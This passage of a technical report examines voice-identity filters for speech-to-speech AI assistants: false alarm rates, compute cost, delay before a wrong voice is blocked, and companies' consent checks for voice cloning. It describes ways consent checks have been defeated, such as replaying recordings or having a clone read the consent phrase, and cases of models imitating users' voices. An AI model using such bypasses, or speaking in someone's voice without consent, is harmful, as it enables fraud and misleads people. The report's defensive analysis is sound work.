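error ≤ 4 × exp(−Δ² / 2σ²)

Here Δ is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of the two average scores, and σ² is the variance of the scores. The limit shrinks very quickly as the voices move apart, but it is valid only if extreme scores are about as rare as in a bell curve, which the variance alone doesn't guarantee. A preset voice that laughs or whispers once an hour could produce far more very low scores than the formula allows.

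A developer therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate directly. To be 95% confident that it is below 1.7 in a million, the filter would have to complete about 1.8 million independent checks of normal speech without an alarm. The 26 test sets in OpenSVBench contain only 1.1 million same-speaker pairs in total. For a preset voice, though, a large developer could easily generate the 500 hours of speech needed for 1.8 million one-second checks. More than 500 hours would be sensible, because the speech would have to cover the languages, emotions and reply lengths that occur in real use, and neighboring checks wouldn't be fully independent.

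### Averaging scores and waiting for a second alarm

A filter can also reduce false alarms by combining several checks before it acts. One way is to average the latest k scores. If each score has a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

Averaging four scores with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 0.08 to about 0.063. In the invented example, this cuts the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.40 from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in a million, which meets the target of interrupting no more than 0.1% of conversations without lowering the threshold. If the scores were fully correlated, averaging would not reduce the standard deviation.

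Averaging the latest four scores delays the alarm. Suppose the voice changes suddenly and the scores drop from 0.70 to 0.10. The average is 0.55 after one low score, 0.40 after two and 0.25 after three, so the filter raises an alarm only at the third. With a hop of one second, the user might hear the wrong voice for about two seconds longer than with single checks. A change that affects only one check would never trigger an alarm.

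Another method interrupts a conversation only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per check would become 1 in 100 million per pair of checks, and the filter would interrupt about 6 in a million conversations. The benefit depends on how often one false alarm follows another. For example, the preset voice could laugh for several seconds and trigger two in a row. If the chance of a second false alarm were 50%, the filter would still interrupt about 3% of conversations. To meet the 0.1% target, that chance would have to be below about 1.7%.

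Overlapping windows make repeated errors more likely. With a two-second window and a one-second hop, neighboring checks share half their audio, so an odd sound can affect both. Windows that don't overlap give more independent evidence, but the second alarm then comes a full window after the first. Both checks may still be wrong if the voice stays in the same unusual mood or language.

Longer windows reduce errors at each check but detect a change of voice more slowly. After a sudden change, a three-second window contains both voices until three seconds have passed. Mixed clips are difficult to judge. In the *Recursive Attentive Pooling* experiments, the error rate for three-second clips was 2.7% when each clip in a pair contained one speaker and 9.8% when one of them contained several.

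A developer can run a fast check and a slow check together. The fast check would use a short window and stop the output only when the score is extremely low, which would catch a sudden change to a very different voice. The slow check would average many scores and use a threshold closer to the preset's normal range, so it could detect gradual drift or a voice that resembles the preset. Both checks add false alarms, so their combined total has to stay within the same limit. Both could still miss a single word spoken in a voice close to the preset.

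## What it costs to check every piece of audio

A voice filter that runs throughout a conversation uses computing power, can delay the assistant's answers, and can let the user hear some of a wrong voice before the filter reacts. OpenAI hasn't published figures for any of these effects for its voice classifier, and no other developer appears to have published them for a similar filter. Measurements of public speaker encoders and OpenAI's prices still allow rough estimates. Computation probably adds about 1% or less to the price of generated speech. The filter adds no delay if it checks the audio during playback, but a user of a full-duplex model would then hear about two seconds of the wrong voice.

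### Computation for each second of speech

If the classifier checks a window of W seconds and moves it forward H seconds at a time (the hop), the encoder processes each second of audio W/H times. With a two-second window and a half-second hop, it processes each second four times.

An encoder's real-time factor is its computing time divided by the length of the audio. *LightCAM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for four encoders on a single processor thread. The last column of this table applies these figures to a filter that processes all audio four times.

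| Encoder | Parameters | Real-time factor | Processor time per minute of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 6.6 million | 0.057 | 13.7 seconds |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 14.7 million | 0.042 | 10.1 seconds |
| CAM++ | 7.2 million | 0.026 | 6.2 seconds |
| LightCAM | 8.2 million | 0.017 | 4.1 seconds |

One thread could therefore check about six continuous streams of speech with ECAPA-TDNN, or almost 15 with LightCAM. The faster encoders weren't noticeably less accurate, since each of the four had an equal error rate between 0.83% and 0.88% on the original VoxCeleb1 list. Cao and colleagues don't name the processor, so the speeds are only a guide to what a company's servers would achieve.

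Longer windows don't require more computation overall if the hop between them grows in proportion. The encoder in *Speaker verification using attentive multi-scale convolutional recurrent network* (2023) performs 0.56 billion multiply-and-add operations for two seconds of speech, 0.84 billion for three and 1.39 billion for five, or about 0.28 billion per second. Checking a five-second window every 2.5 seconds would therefore take about as much computation as checking a one-second window every half second.

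An encoder's number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. *Small footprint Text-Independent Speaker Verification for Embedded Systems* (2020) compares its encoder with one that has six times as many parameters but needs 30 times as many operations. The number of operations may not predict speed either. *Towards Lightweight Applications* (2021) describes an encoder that ran four times as fast as an earlier one with the same number of operations, possibly because the earlier one had more layers to run in sequence.

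The choice of encoder can still greatly change how much computing is needed. The w2v-BERT 2.0 system with the lowest error rates on VoxCeleb1 has 586 million parameters, 40 times as many as ECAPA-TDNN. If it also took 40 times as long to run, it would fully occupy almost seven threads for one stream of speech.

### Comparison with the price of generated speech

OpenAI charges $64 per million audio output tokens for gpt-realtime-2.1, its turn-based speech model. The assistant's speech uses one token per 50 milliseconds, or 1,200 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live usage and costs*, so a minute of speech costs about $0.077. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 per minute of conversation, including silence, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

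OpenAI rents out containers, small isolated computers where its models can run programs, but doesn't sell processor time on its own. A container costs $0.0015 a minute with one gigabyte of memory and $0.006 with four. OpenAI doesn't specify how fast their processors are, but if either container provides a thread as fast as the one Cao and colleagues used, checking a minute of speech with ECAPA-TDNN would cost $0.00025 to $0.001, depending on the container, or 0.3% to 1.3% of the price of the speech. With LightCAM, it would cost 0.1% to 0.5% of that price.

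Both sides of this comparison are retail prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The cost of computation would become a serious argument against a filter only if the estimate were too low by a factor of ten or more. The hypothetical 40-fold increase for w2v-BERT 2.0 would exceed that threshold. At the higher container price, checks with that model would cost about $0.04 a minute, more than half the price of the speech.

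### Reusing earlier computation

Most of the repeated work is avoidable. With a two-second window and a half-second hop, three-quarters of each window was already in the previous one. An encoder that works on frames 10 milliseconds apart would process 200 frames at every check, although only 50 are new. If the filter stores the features of the older frames, it only has to run the encoder on the new ones.

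It then has to combine the features across the window again, which takes little work. If the encoder averages them, the filter can keep a running total S:

S_new = S_old + (features of the 50 new frames) − (features of the 50 oldest frames)

Dividing S by 200 gives the new average. Each second of speech passes through the encoder about once instead of four times, which would cut ECAPA-TDNN's processor time from 10.1 to about 2.5 seconds per minute. Processor time also barely depends on the window length anymore, so a filter could run both a fast check on one second and a slow check on ten seconds using little more processor time than one check alone.

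Many encoders don't let the filter reuse the features of old frames exactly. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the encoders with context-aware masking compute an average over the whole clip and use it to adjust every frame. When the window moves, that average changes, and so do the features of the old frames. Convolution layers also use neighboring frames on both sides, so the filter has to recompute the last few frames when more audio arrives. A developer could replace the whole-clip average with one over past frames only, but would need to retrain the encoder and measure its accuracy again.

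The reference embedding has to be computed only once. The survey *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (2024) describes a design that uses a large encoder for this step and a small one for the frequent checks. A developer with a few preset voices could compute each reference once for all its users. The survey also covers ways to shrink the encoder, such as storing its parameters with fewer digits or training a small encoder to reproduce a large one's results.

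A developer also needs enough capacity for peak traffic. When OpenAI tried GPT-Live on real traffic before launch, a supporting component reached its limit earlier than load tests had predicted, and requests to the voice model piled up. Uberti and Malkani conclude that the ordinary processors and network connections around the model have to scale with its graphics chips. A service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations, in which the assistant speaks half the time, would need about 8,400 threads to run ECAPA-TDNN without reuse, or about 850 to run LightCAM with full reuse.

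### Checking before playback or alongside it

OpenAI reports that GPT-4o takes 320 milliseconds on average to answer speech. A filter would lengthen this wait if it held back each answer until it had checked, for example, the first two seconds of audio. A model that generates speech at twice playback speed would need one second to produce that audio. If the check took another 0.1 seconds, the average wait would rise from 0.32 to 1.42 seconds. If the model generated speech only at playback speed, the wait would be 2.42 seconds.

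The 0.1 seconds is realistic, since ECAPA-TDNN would take 0.084 seconds to process the window at the measured speed. Nearly all of the added wait comes from collecting enough speech to judge. A half-second window would reduce the added wait, but the wait would still nearly double at twice playback speed, and speaker encoders make many more errors on such short clips.

A filter can avoid delaying the audio by checking it as it plays. OpenAI hasn't said whether its classifier does this or holds audio back until the check is done. GPT-4o's average response time would leave little time to hold audio back, but the company doesn't say whether the classifier was running when it measured this.

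Outside developers face the same choice when they check what an assistant says. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends that most applications monitor the transcript while the conversation continues. It warns that "buffering adds latency" and that a correction can't take back speech the caller has already heard. GPT-Live can send the developer's server the assistant's audio as well as the transcript, so a developer could run a separate speaker check on the audio. The server can't control playback through this copy of the audio, so the application would also need a way to mute the assistant.

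### How much of the wrong voice a user hears

Suppose playback starts as soon as the model begins generating an answer, and the voice changes p seconds into it. The filter needs W seconds of the new voice to judge it, so the model has to generate p + W seconds of audio. At r times playback speed, this takes (p + W)/r seconds, and the check takes another c seconds. By then the user has heard that many seconds of the answer, of which the first p were in the right voice. The user therefore hears this many seconds of the wrong one:

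max(0, (p + W)/r + c − p)

If a classifier checks two-second windows and the voice changes three seconds into the audio, the window that catches the change ends at five seconds. A model that generates at twice playback speed reaches that point after 2.5 seconds. If the check takes 0.1 seconds, the block comes at 2.6 seconds, 0.4 seconds before the user would hear the wrong voice. With a model that generates at playback speed, the block comes at 5.1 seconds, after the user has heard 2.1 seconds of the wrong voice.

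| Voice changes after | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 1 second | 2.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds | none |
| 10 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | none |

A model that generates audio faster than playback builds up a lead during the answer, which gives the filter time to finish its check. After (W + rc)/(r − 1) seconds, the lead is long enough for the filter to block any change of voice before the user hears it. This takes 2.2 seconds at twice playback speed and 10.6 seconds at 1.2 times playback speed. A model that generates at exactly playback speed never builds up a lead, so the user always hears W + c seconds of a changed voice before the filter blocks it.

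The exposure will differ somewhat with real filters. If a filter checks every half second of audio, the check may come up to half a second after the new voice has filled the window. Requiring two alarms in a row adds another half second. But the filter may raise an alarm earlier, when only part of the window is in the wrong voice. A short playback delay shortens the exposure by the same amount.

Turn-based models can generate audio well ahead of playback. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) reports that its model, which can speak in a copied voice, generates audio 2.3 times as fast as playback. According to OpenAI's reference manual for its Realtime API, the server produces audio "faster than realtime". In the forum thread *Realtime API Details (Costs, Usage, etc.)*, a developer asked the model to count to 100 and interrupted it. The audio for 1 to 38 had already arrived, but only 1 to 5 had played.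 This suggests that the model generated audio roughly seven or eight times as fast as playback. At that speed, the user would hear only about 0.4 seconds of an answer that began in the wrong voice.

This lead helps only if the system can still discard the unplayed audio. In the developer's test, the audio for the numbers 6 to 38 was already in the application, so a block on the server might not have stopped it. The server could instead hold each stretch of audio until it passes the check. After the first few seconds, the model would be far enough ahead of playback that this wouldn't cause a pause.

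### Why full-duplex models have almost no lead

A turn-based model has the user's whole message before it answers, so it can generate the reply as fast as its hardware allows. A full-duplex model chooses each piece of speech partly from what the user is doing at that moment, so it can't generate the next piece until the next moment's audio arrives. With a faster processor, it would finish each piece sooner and then wait for that audio.

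*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), in which full-duplex models talk to each other, shows this dependence. The models advance in 80-millisecond steps, and at each step a model receives the audio its partner produced in the previous step. A full-duplex model can't run slower than playback for long either. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) states that it must process each 80-millisecond frame within 80 milliseconds, or frames pile up and the delay keeps growing. So r has to stay close to 1.

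Some full-duplex models work in longer steps, which leaves a little time for checking. According to *D2* (2026), MiniCPM-o 4.5 processes one second at a time. *DuplexOmni* (2026) aims to generate each stretch of audio before it finishes playing. If a model generated a one-second stretch in 0.4 seconds, the filter would gain up to 0.6 seconds, and the user would hear about 1.5 seconds of the wrong voice instead of 2.1.

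Audio waiting in the user's app can provide a similar margin. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* notes that the player may still have a second of audio queued when the server finishes generating. If the app discarded this audio when the classifier raised an alarm, the exposure would fall from 2.1 seconds to 1.1. But a long queue makes an assistant slower to respond, and Uberti and Malkani describe reducing buffering throughout GPT-Live for that reason.

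OpenAI seems to run GPT-Live's safety checks alongside the conversation. In InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), Uberti says that the company had to rethink how it sends voice data to its safety systems, and that this work was easier to optimize outside the critical path. He doesn't mention a check of the speaker's identity. If GPT-Live has one and it works this way, the check won't slow the conversation, but it can't stop the first moments of an imitation. Each second that an overloaded server delayed the check would let the user hear another second of the wrong voice.

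At an ordinary speaking rate, 2.1 seconds is about five words, which is enough to startle a user who hears their own voice but too little for most kinds of fraud. A one-second window would roughly halve the exposure but cause more errors at each check.

### What a wrongly ended conversation costs

A false alarm costs a developer little money. GPT-Live bills 15 seconds when an application opens a new connection of the type browsers usually use, but counts them toward the new session. If the user needs an extra minute to reconnect and repeat what they said, the voice charge is $0.05. These charges would total about $21 per million conversations at a false alarm rate of 0.042%, one of several rates that fit OpenAI's test, and $2,100 at 4.2%. Checking a million conversations with ECAPA-TDNN would cost roughly $1,300 to $5,000 if each contained five minutes of generated speech.

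The harm to users is harder to estimate. If each false alarm wasted one minute, users would lose about seven hours per million conversations at the lower rate and nearly 700 hours at the higher one. An interruption can also do more harm than wasting a minute, since a caller whose assistant is booking an appointment may not know whether the booking went through. OpenAI's migration guide advises developers to check this before retrying when a response is lost.

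A filter could make false alarms less disruptive by pausing the audio at the first alarm and ending the conversation only if the next check also raises an alarm. The user would hear no more of a wrong voice during the pause. If the filter checked twice a second and 1 in 10,000 checks raised a false alarm, a half-second pause would occur about once every 83 minutes of generated speech.

Muting the audio wouldn't be enough after a confirmed imitation. OpenAI warns that speech an application withholds from the caller remains in GPT-Live's context, where the model could continue from it. Developers can instead start a new session from a saved text history, which doesn't contain the copied voice. A system could therefore end the faulty session and resume the conversation automatically in a new one. A user cut off by a false alarm would then lose a few seconds instead of the whole conversation.

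## What developers' documents say about their voice safeguards

Besides filtering the assistant's output, a developer can control whose voice people hear by restricting the voices that customers may choose, requiring the speaker's consent before anyone creates a new voice, or marking the audio so that investigators can trace it. OpenAI, xAI and Google now all let customers create voices, and their guides mainly cover how to create a voice and, for copied voices, the speaker's consent. None of these guides describes a live check on who is speaking, like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4o in 2024. The documents show what the companies have promised, but contain almost no measurements of how well the safeguards work.

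| Control | When it acts | Effect on deliberate copying | Effect on accidental imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of preset voices | Before the conversation | Removes the official way to choose someone's voice | Gives a filter a reference, but can't stop the model from slipping |
| Consent check | When a customer creates a voice | Blocks copies of people who haven't agreed | None |
| Speaker check on live output | During the conversation | Blocks voices other than the permitted ones | Blocks the imitation or cuts it short |
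| Watermark | Afterwards | Helps to trace the audio to a generator | Helps to establish that a model produced the voice |

### OpenAI's move from preset to custom voices

For more than a year after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI offered most outside developers only a short list of voices. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (28 August 2025) that its Realtime API used preset voices "to help prevent malicious actors from impersonating others". The list then contained ten voices, two of them new.

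Less than four months later, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to Custom Voices, which let a business speak to its customers in a voice copied from a recording. OpenAI restricted them to "eligible customers" for safety but did not publish the criteria. Salama also reported, without giving figures, that new versions of two smaller speech models kept a custom voice more consistent than the earlier versions had.

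According to OpenAI's current guide, creating a voice requires two recordings of the same person. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The other recording is a sample of up to 60 seconds, and the model copies its tone, pauses and habits. For GPT-Live, the sample must contain at least five seconds of speech. The request fails if the speaker departs from the consent script or if the speakers in the two recordings don't match. Each organization can create up to 20 voices and can reuse one consent recording for several attempts with the same speaker.

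OpenAI doesn't explain how it matches the speakers, but speaker verification is the obvious method. The task is much easier than filtering a live conversation because the program makes one comparison instead of hundreds, and a speaker it wrongly rejects only has to record again. OpenAI can therefore use a threshold that would be far too strict for a live filter.

OpenAI also lets customers create a voice from a written description of qualities such as accent, pitch, perceived age and hoarseness. All API customers can use this option to create up to 100 voices per organization, which work only with GPT-Live. They don't need a recording or consent, because the voice isn't copied from a real speaker. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, public figure or fictional character. It also warns customers that someone else may generate a similar voice.

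### What custom voices do to an approved list

When OpenAI offered only preset voices, it had chosen every voice and could test its classifier on each. With voices created from descriptions, a customer can start using one that nobody at OpenAI has heard, and it counts as approved simply because it came from a permitted procedure. The customer doesn't hear the voice at first either, because OpenAI returns only an identifier and the original description.

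This makes a check against a general list almost useless. Suppose again that a random person's voice has a 1% chance of passing as any given approved voice. About 10% of imitations would pass a check against ten presets. If an organization added 20 recorded and 100 described voices, for a total of 130, about 73% would pass (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Almost any voice would pass a check against a list that covered all of OpenAI's customers.

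A check against the voice chosen for the session doesn't have this problem. OpenAI requires GPT-Live customers to choose a custom voice when the session begins and to start a new session to change it, so a classifier could use one reference for the whole conversation.

A saved voice's original sample may be a poor reference for speaker verification. If a voice was created from a description, OpenAI advises customers to repeat that description in the session's instructions. If it was created from a recording, OpenAI advises them to specify an accent there, for example with "Speak Irish English". The same saved voice could therefore sound different under different instructions, and speaker verification works poorly when the accent changes. A developer could get a better reference by generating a few sentences with the saved voice under the session's instructions.

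Custom voices also create cases in which the assistant should sound like the user. xAI's *Custom Voices* offers the feature to people who want to narrate podcasts in their own voice and to people who have lost the ability to speak. If a customer talks to an assistant that uses a copy of their own voice, a filter that compares the output with both the user's voice and the reference voice would raise alarms almost at random, because the two are nearly identical. A filter that compares the output only with the session's reference voice avoids this problem.

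### The dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice

In May 2024, OpenAI stopped using Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers. She had earlier declined OpenAI's request to voice the assistant. OpenAI denied imitating her and said that Sky was the natural voice of a different professional actor.

Nobody in this dispute claimed that the model had changed voice. OpenAI said Sky spoke in the voice the company had recorded and approved. If so, even a perfect voice classifier would not have blocked any of its speech. A classifier can check whether the output matches its reference voice, but not whether the developer should have chosen that voice.

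A similarity score alone can't settle that question either. Suppose 1 adult in 100,000 sounds enough like an actor to confuse people who know them both. Among five billion adults, that would be 50,000 people, and nobody would expect the actor to get their permission. A complaint about resemblance becomes serious when many listeners recognize a particular person, or when there is evidence that the developer wanted them to.

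Voices made from descriptions raise the same problem, but there is no actor who can explain where the voice came from. OpenAI's rule is about the wording of the request, but a customer could describe a famous person's accent, age, pitch and hoarseness without naming them. OpenAI suggests changing one quality at a time and comparing the results, which is sensible advice for designing a voice but would also help someone get closer to a particular person's voice. OpenAI could guard against this by comparing each finished voice with recordings of prominent people, but its guide doesn't describe such a check.

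### Consumer Reports' test of six cloning services

The best outside evidence on consent checks comes from tests of commercial voice-cloning services. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six of them in March 2025. Its director of technology policy, Brookman (2025), described the test to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. For each service, researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio.

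The researchers easily cloned a voice with four of the six services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent and only asked the researchers to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. Four of the six, including Descript, let customers open an account and create clones with only a name, an email address or both.

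Of the two stronger safeguards, Resemble AI's required a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but according to NBC Miami, the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's required a particular consent statement, which an impostor would be unlikely to find in existing recordings of the speaker but could still produce with another cloning service.

The test is good evidence that a tick-box does nothing to stop someone willing to lie. It can't establish how often the better checks fail, since the researchers tested only six companies, picked to represent a range of practices. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on information the companies self-reported and that some didn't respond. Conditions have also changed since March 2025, most clearly at Speechify.

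### Why a spoken phrase is only partial proof of consent

A consent check has to establish that the speaker was present and agreed, and it is easy to defeat unless it matches both the words and the voice. Matching the words to a required phrase stops an impostor from submitting an unrelated clip of the speaker, and matching the voice to the speaker's stops the impostor from reading the phrase themselves.

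Speechify's products had this weakness, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the students found that it accepted any words. A user could also skip the script by uploading a file. The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. They wrote the complaint to argue for legal action against Speechify, so it isn't a neutral review, but regulators could easily repeat the tests.

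On 23 September 2026, Speechify stopped accepting self-declared consent from developers who use its API. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the speaker now has to read a single-use phrase, issued by the company, that expires after a short time. Speechify checks the wording and rejects the request if the consenting speaker isn't the person being cloned. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered cloning without such a check "a safety liability". The change applies to the API, while the students had tested Speechify's consumer products. Clones that customers made under the old rules still work.

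Speechify's single-use phrase is a better defense against old recordings than OpenAI's fixed sentence. An impostor could trick a speaker into reading OpenAI's sentence once and use the recording later, but would need to get the speaker to read the right Speechify phrase before it expired.

Neither method is a reliable defense against synthetic speech. An impostor could clone the target's voice with another service, then have the clone read whatever phrase appears and produce the longer sample. The speakers in the two recordings would match because both came from one generator. The resulting voice would be a copy of a copy and might sound worse. To prevent this attack, the company would need a program that detects synthetic speech, and neither OpenAI nor Speechify mentions one in its account of the consent check.

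### xAI's two-step check and its second route

xAI uses the same two comparisons. In its web console, the speaker reads a verification phrase, which a speech recognizer transcribes and matches in real time. xAI then computes speaker embeddings from this clip and from the full recording to confirm that they come from the same person. The process takes under two minutes, and the voice then works in xAI's speech-to-speech API as well as in its text-to-speech service.

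xAI claims that customers "can't clone someone else's voice". This is stronger than the method justifies. Embedding comparisons sometimes accept the wrong person, a clone from another service could read the phrase, and xAI publishes no error rate or threshold. Social Media Today also judged that the process "isn't foolproof" when it reported the launch.

xAI's *Custom Voices* guide for developers, updated on 15 October 2026, describes a way to create a voice without the check. Customers with an Enterprise contract can send an audio file to the API, and nothing else is required. The other fields are labels such as name, accent and tone. There is no field for a verification phrase, so xAI has no second clip to compare with the first. The guide's list of errors doesn't include a mismatched speaker either.

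This conflicts with xAI's announcement that "every custom voice" passes both steps and that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording. xAI may rely on contracts with its Enterprise customers or check their speakers another way, but it doesn't say so in either document. A contract could deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but it wouldn't stop an employee from uploading the wrong person's voice.

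The guide also sets no minimum length for the reference clip, whereas OpenAI requires five seconds of speech for GPT-Live. If the console accepted one-second clips, its speaker comparison would be much less reliable, because encoders' error rates are several times higher on clips that short.

xAI offers custom voices only in the United States, and not in Illinois. It gives no reason, but a plausible one is that Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint. If so, the law also matters to the design of a live filter. A filter that compares the output with the session's own voice needs no biometric data about the user, while one that also compares it with the user's voice has to compute the user's speaker embedding.

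### Google's separation of conversation and cloning

Google describes its voice-creation tools in its guide *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, and treats text-to-speech as separate from the Live API for spoken conversation. Developers who use the Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models can choose from 30 main preset voices and a library of several hundred more. They can also design a voice from a description or replicate a speaker's voice from a reference recording and consent audio. Each project can store up to 200 designed and replicated voices. Google doesn't explain in the guide what the speaker has to say in the consent audio or whether it checks that the voices in the two recordings match.

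The separation has a safety benefit that Google doesn't advertise. These models accept only text, so an assistant that uses one as the last stage of a cascade can't accidentally imitate the user. Google recommends the smaller of the two models for such assistants. The benefit would disappear if custom voices moved into live models. Developers are interested in that change, and in October 2026 Google's developer forum had a thread on supporting custom voices in Gemini 3.8 Live.

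A model's voice can drift even when its input is text. Google tells developers that long character descriptions are the most common cause of drift in these models. It also warns against adding instructions such as "do not switch speaker identity", because extra text makes drift worse. It says the models rely first on the reference audio. This suggests that an instruction to keep the same voice can be counterproductive, though Google publishes no measurements and the advice may not apply to other companies' models.

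These are the main differences between the companies' procedures for creating a voice:

| Procedure | What the speaker records | Does the company match the speaker? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from a recording | Fixed consent sentence and a sample | Yes | 20 per organization |
| OpenAI, from a description | Nothing | There is no speaker to match | 100 per organization |
| xAI, in the console | Verification phrase and a sample | Yes | 30 per team |
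| xAI, through the Enterprise API | A sample | No match described | 30 per team |
| Google, replication | Consent audio and a sample | Not explained | 200 per project, including designed voices |
| Speechify, through the API | Single-use phrase and a sample | Yes | Not stated |

Users' experience with Gemini suggests that a documented setting doesn't always work. In *Field report*, a post on the same forum, a developer who translates church services live from Spanish to English complained that a Google translation model silently ignored the chosen voice and that its voice drifted within a session. The developer had repeated the tests on real sermon audio in July 2026. This is one report about a preview model, and drift alone isn't imitation. But live translation would be a good place to look for imitation, because the model processes the same person's speech for 60 to 90 minutes and voices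 the translation.

Preset voices can also change when the developer updates the model. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live’s voices don’t sound like they should* reports that the assistant's voices changed in cadence and tone, and sometimes switched accents, from one week to the next. After such an update, a filter that used the old reference would raise more false alarms, while one that always took a new reference from the updated model would miss the change. A developer should therefore compare each new version of a voice with the old one before release.

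### Watermarks and records for tracing a voice

A watermark helps after the audio has reached a listener. Google Cloud states that speech from its Gemini 3.1 Flash text-to-speech model carries the SynthID watermark, which OpenAI also adds to supported audio from its new voice models. OpenAI tells customers who create voices from descriptions to preserve watermarks and inform listeners that the speech is artificial.

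The watermark identifies audio as synthetic but doesn't identify the voice. If GPT-Live switched from its preset voice to a user's, the audio before and after the switch could carry the same watermark. An investigator would still need speaker verification to establish whose voice the model had copied.

Tracing a deliberate copy to a customer also requires records. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company keeps the recorded phrase as evidence for the voice. Consumer Reports recommends that cloning companies collect credit card details, watermark their audio and offer a tool that detects their own output. These steps make abuse riskier for the customer, but they don't help much when the customer paid with a stolen card or the victim has already sent the money.

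Privacy settings can limit the evidence of voice imitation. OpenAI lets eligible organizations use GPT-Live under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which stored session recordings aren't available to them. If a caller complained that an assistant run under this arrangement had used their voice, OpenAI would have no stored recording to examine, so the caller would need their own recording or one made by the business that ran the assistant. A live filter could still provide some evidence, because a developer could log the time and similarity score of each alarm without keeping any audio.

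### Whether companies check the voice during a conversation

Of the three large developers, only OpenAI has documents describing a program that checks the speaker's identity in live output, and that description is from August 2024. Its gpt-realtime announcement a year later mentions "active classifiers" that can halt a conversation, but only for content that breaks its guidelines. OpenAI's guide to custom voices describes matching the speaker when a customer creates a voice, but doesn't mention matching the output afterwards. The xAI announcement and guide and Google's text-to-speech guide don't mention an output check either, though unauthorized imitation is less likely in text-to-speech.

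These omissions are weak evidence that the companies run no such check. OpenAI described its 2024 classifier in a safety report, so a customer who read only its product announcements might never have learned of it. A company may also leave a filter undisclosed so that attackers can't easily study it.

A business that runs a telephone service would want to know about a filter that could end its calls by mistake, especially if its custom voice were unusually expressive. OpenAI warns customers about halts for harmful content, so the lack of any mention of an identity check makes it somewhat less likely that one covers custom voices. Such a check would also be harder to operate for voices created from descriptions, because the company would have to prepare a reference for each new voice. OpenAI could settle this by stating which of its current models have an identity check and what happens to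 the conversation when it flags a voice.

Consent checks can't replace a live check because they depend on a customer asking for a voice. When a model unintentionally imitates a user's voice, nobody submits a recording or reads a phrase. Even if xAI matched every speaker perfectly in its console, its speech-to-speech model might still imitate the person it was talking to.

### The objection that cloning is available elsewhere

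One argument against strict voice filters is that fraudsters have little reason to try to get past ChatGPT's classifier for a few seconds of copied speech when anyone can buy voice cloning elsewhere. Speechify advertises a plan that includes it for $19 a month, and NVIDIA's PersonaPlex is public. Brookman told the Senate subcommittee that current tools can even change a scammer's voice into someone else's in real time, while the scammer is talking with a victim.

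This objection is persuasive for deliberate fraud. A filter on one assistant will prevent few scams while cheaper and easier tools remain available. It may still prevent some, because a speech-to-speech model can hold a whole conversation by itself, whereas a simple cloning tool needs a person to write or speak the words. An assistant with a copied voice could call many victims at once. But xAI and OpenAI already sell conversational models with custom voices, so their consent checks probably matter more than an output filter for preventing this kind of abuse.

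The objection doesn't apply when the model copies a user's voice by accident. The user never asked for a clone, and the existence of cloning services doesn't make them more willing to hear one. They also can't protect themselves by choosing a company with better consent rules, because accidental copying involves no consent step. Only the developer can prevent the imitation, by training the model better, keeping the user's voice out of the component that generates speech, or filtering the output.

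The harm from a model imitating a user's voice is usually small, but it could be more serious when a business records its calls. If an assistant accidentally said "yes, that's fine" in a customer's voice, the recording would appear to show the customer agreeing to something they had never accepted. The customer could dispute it only if someone checked whether a model had produced those words.
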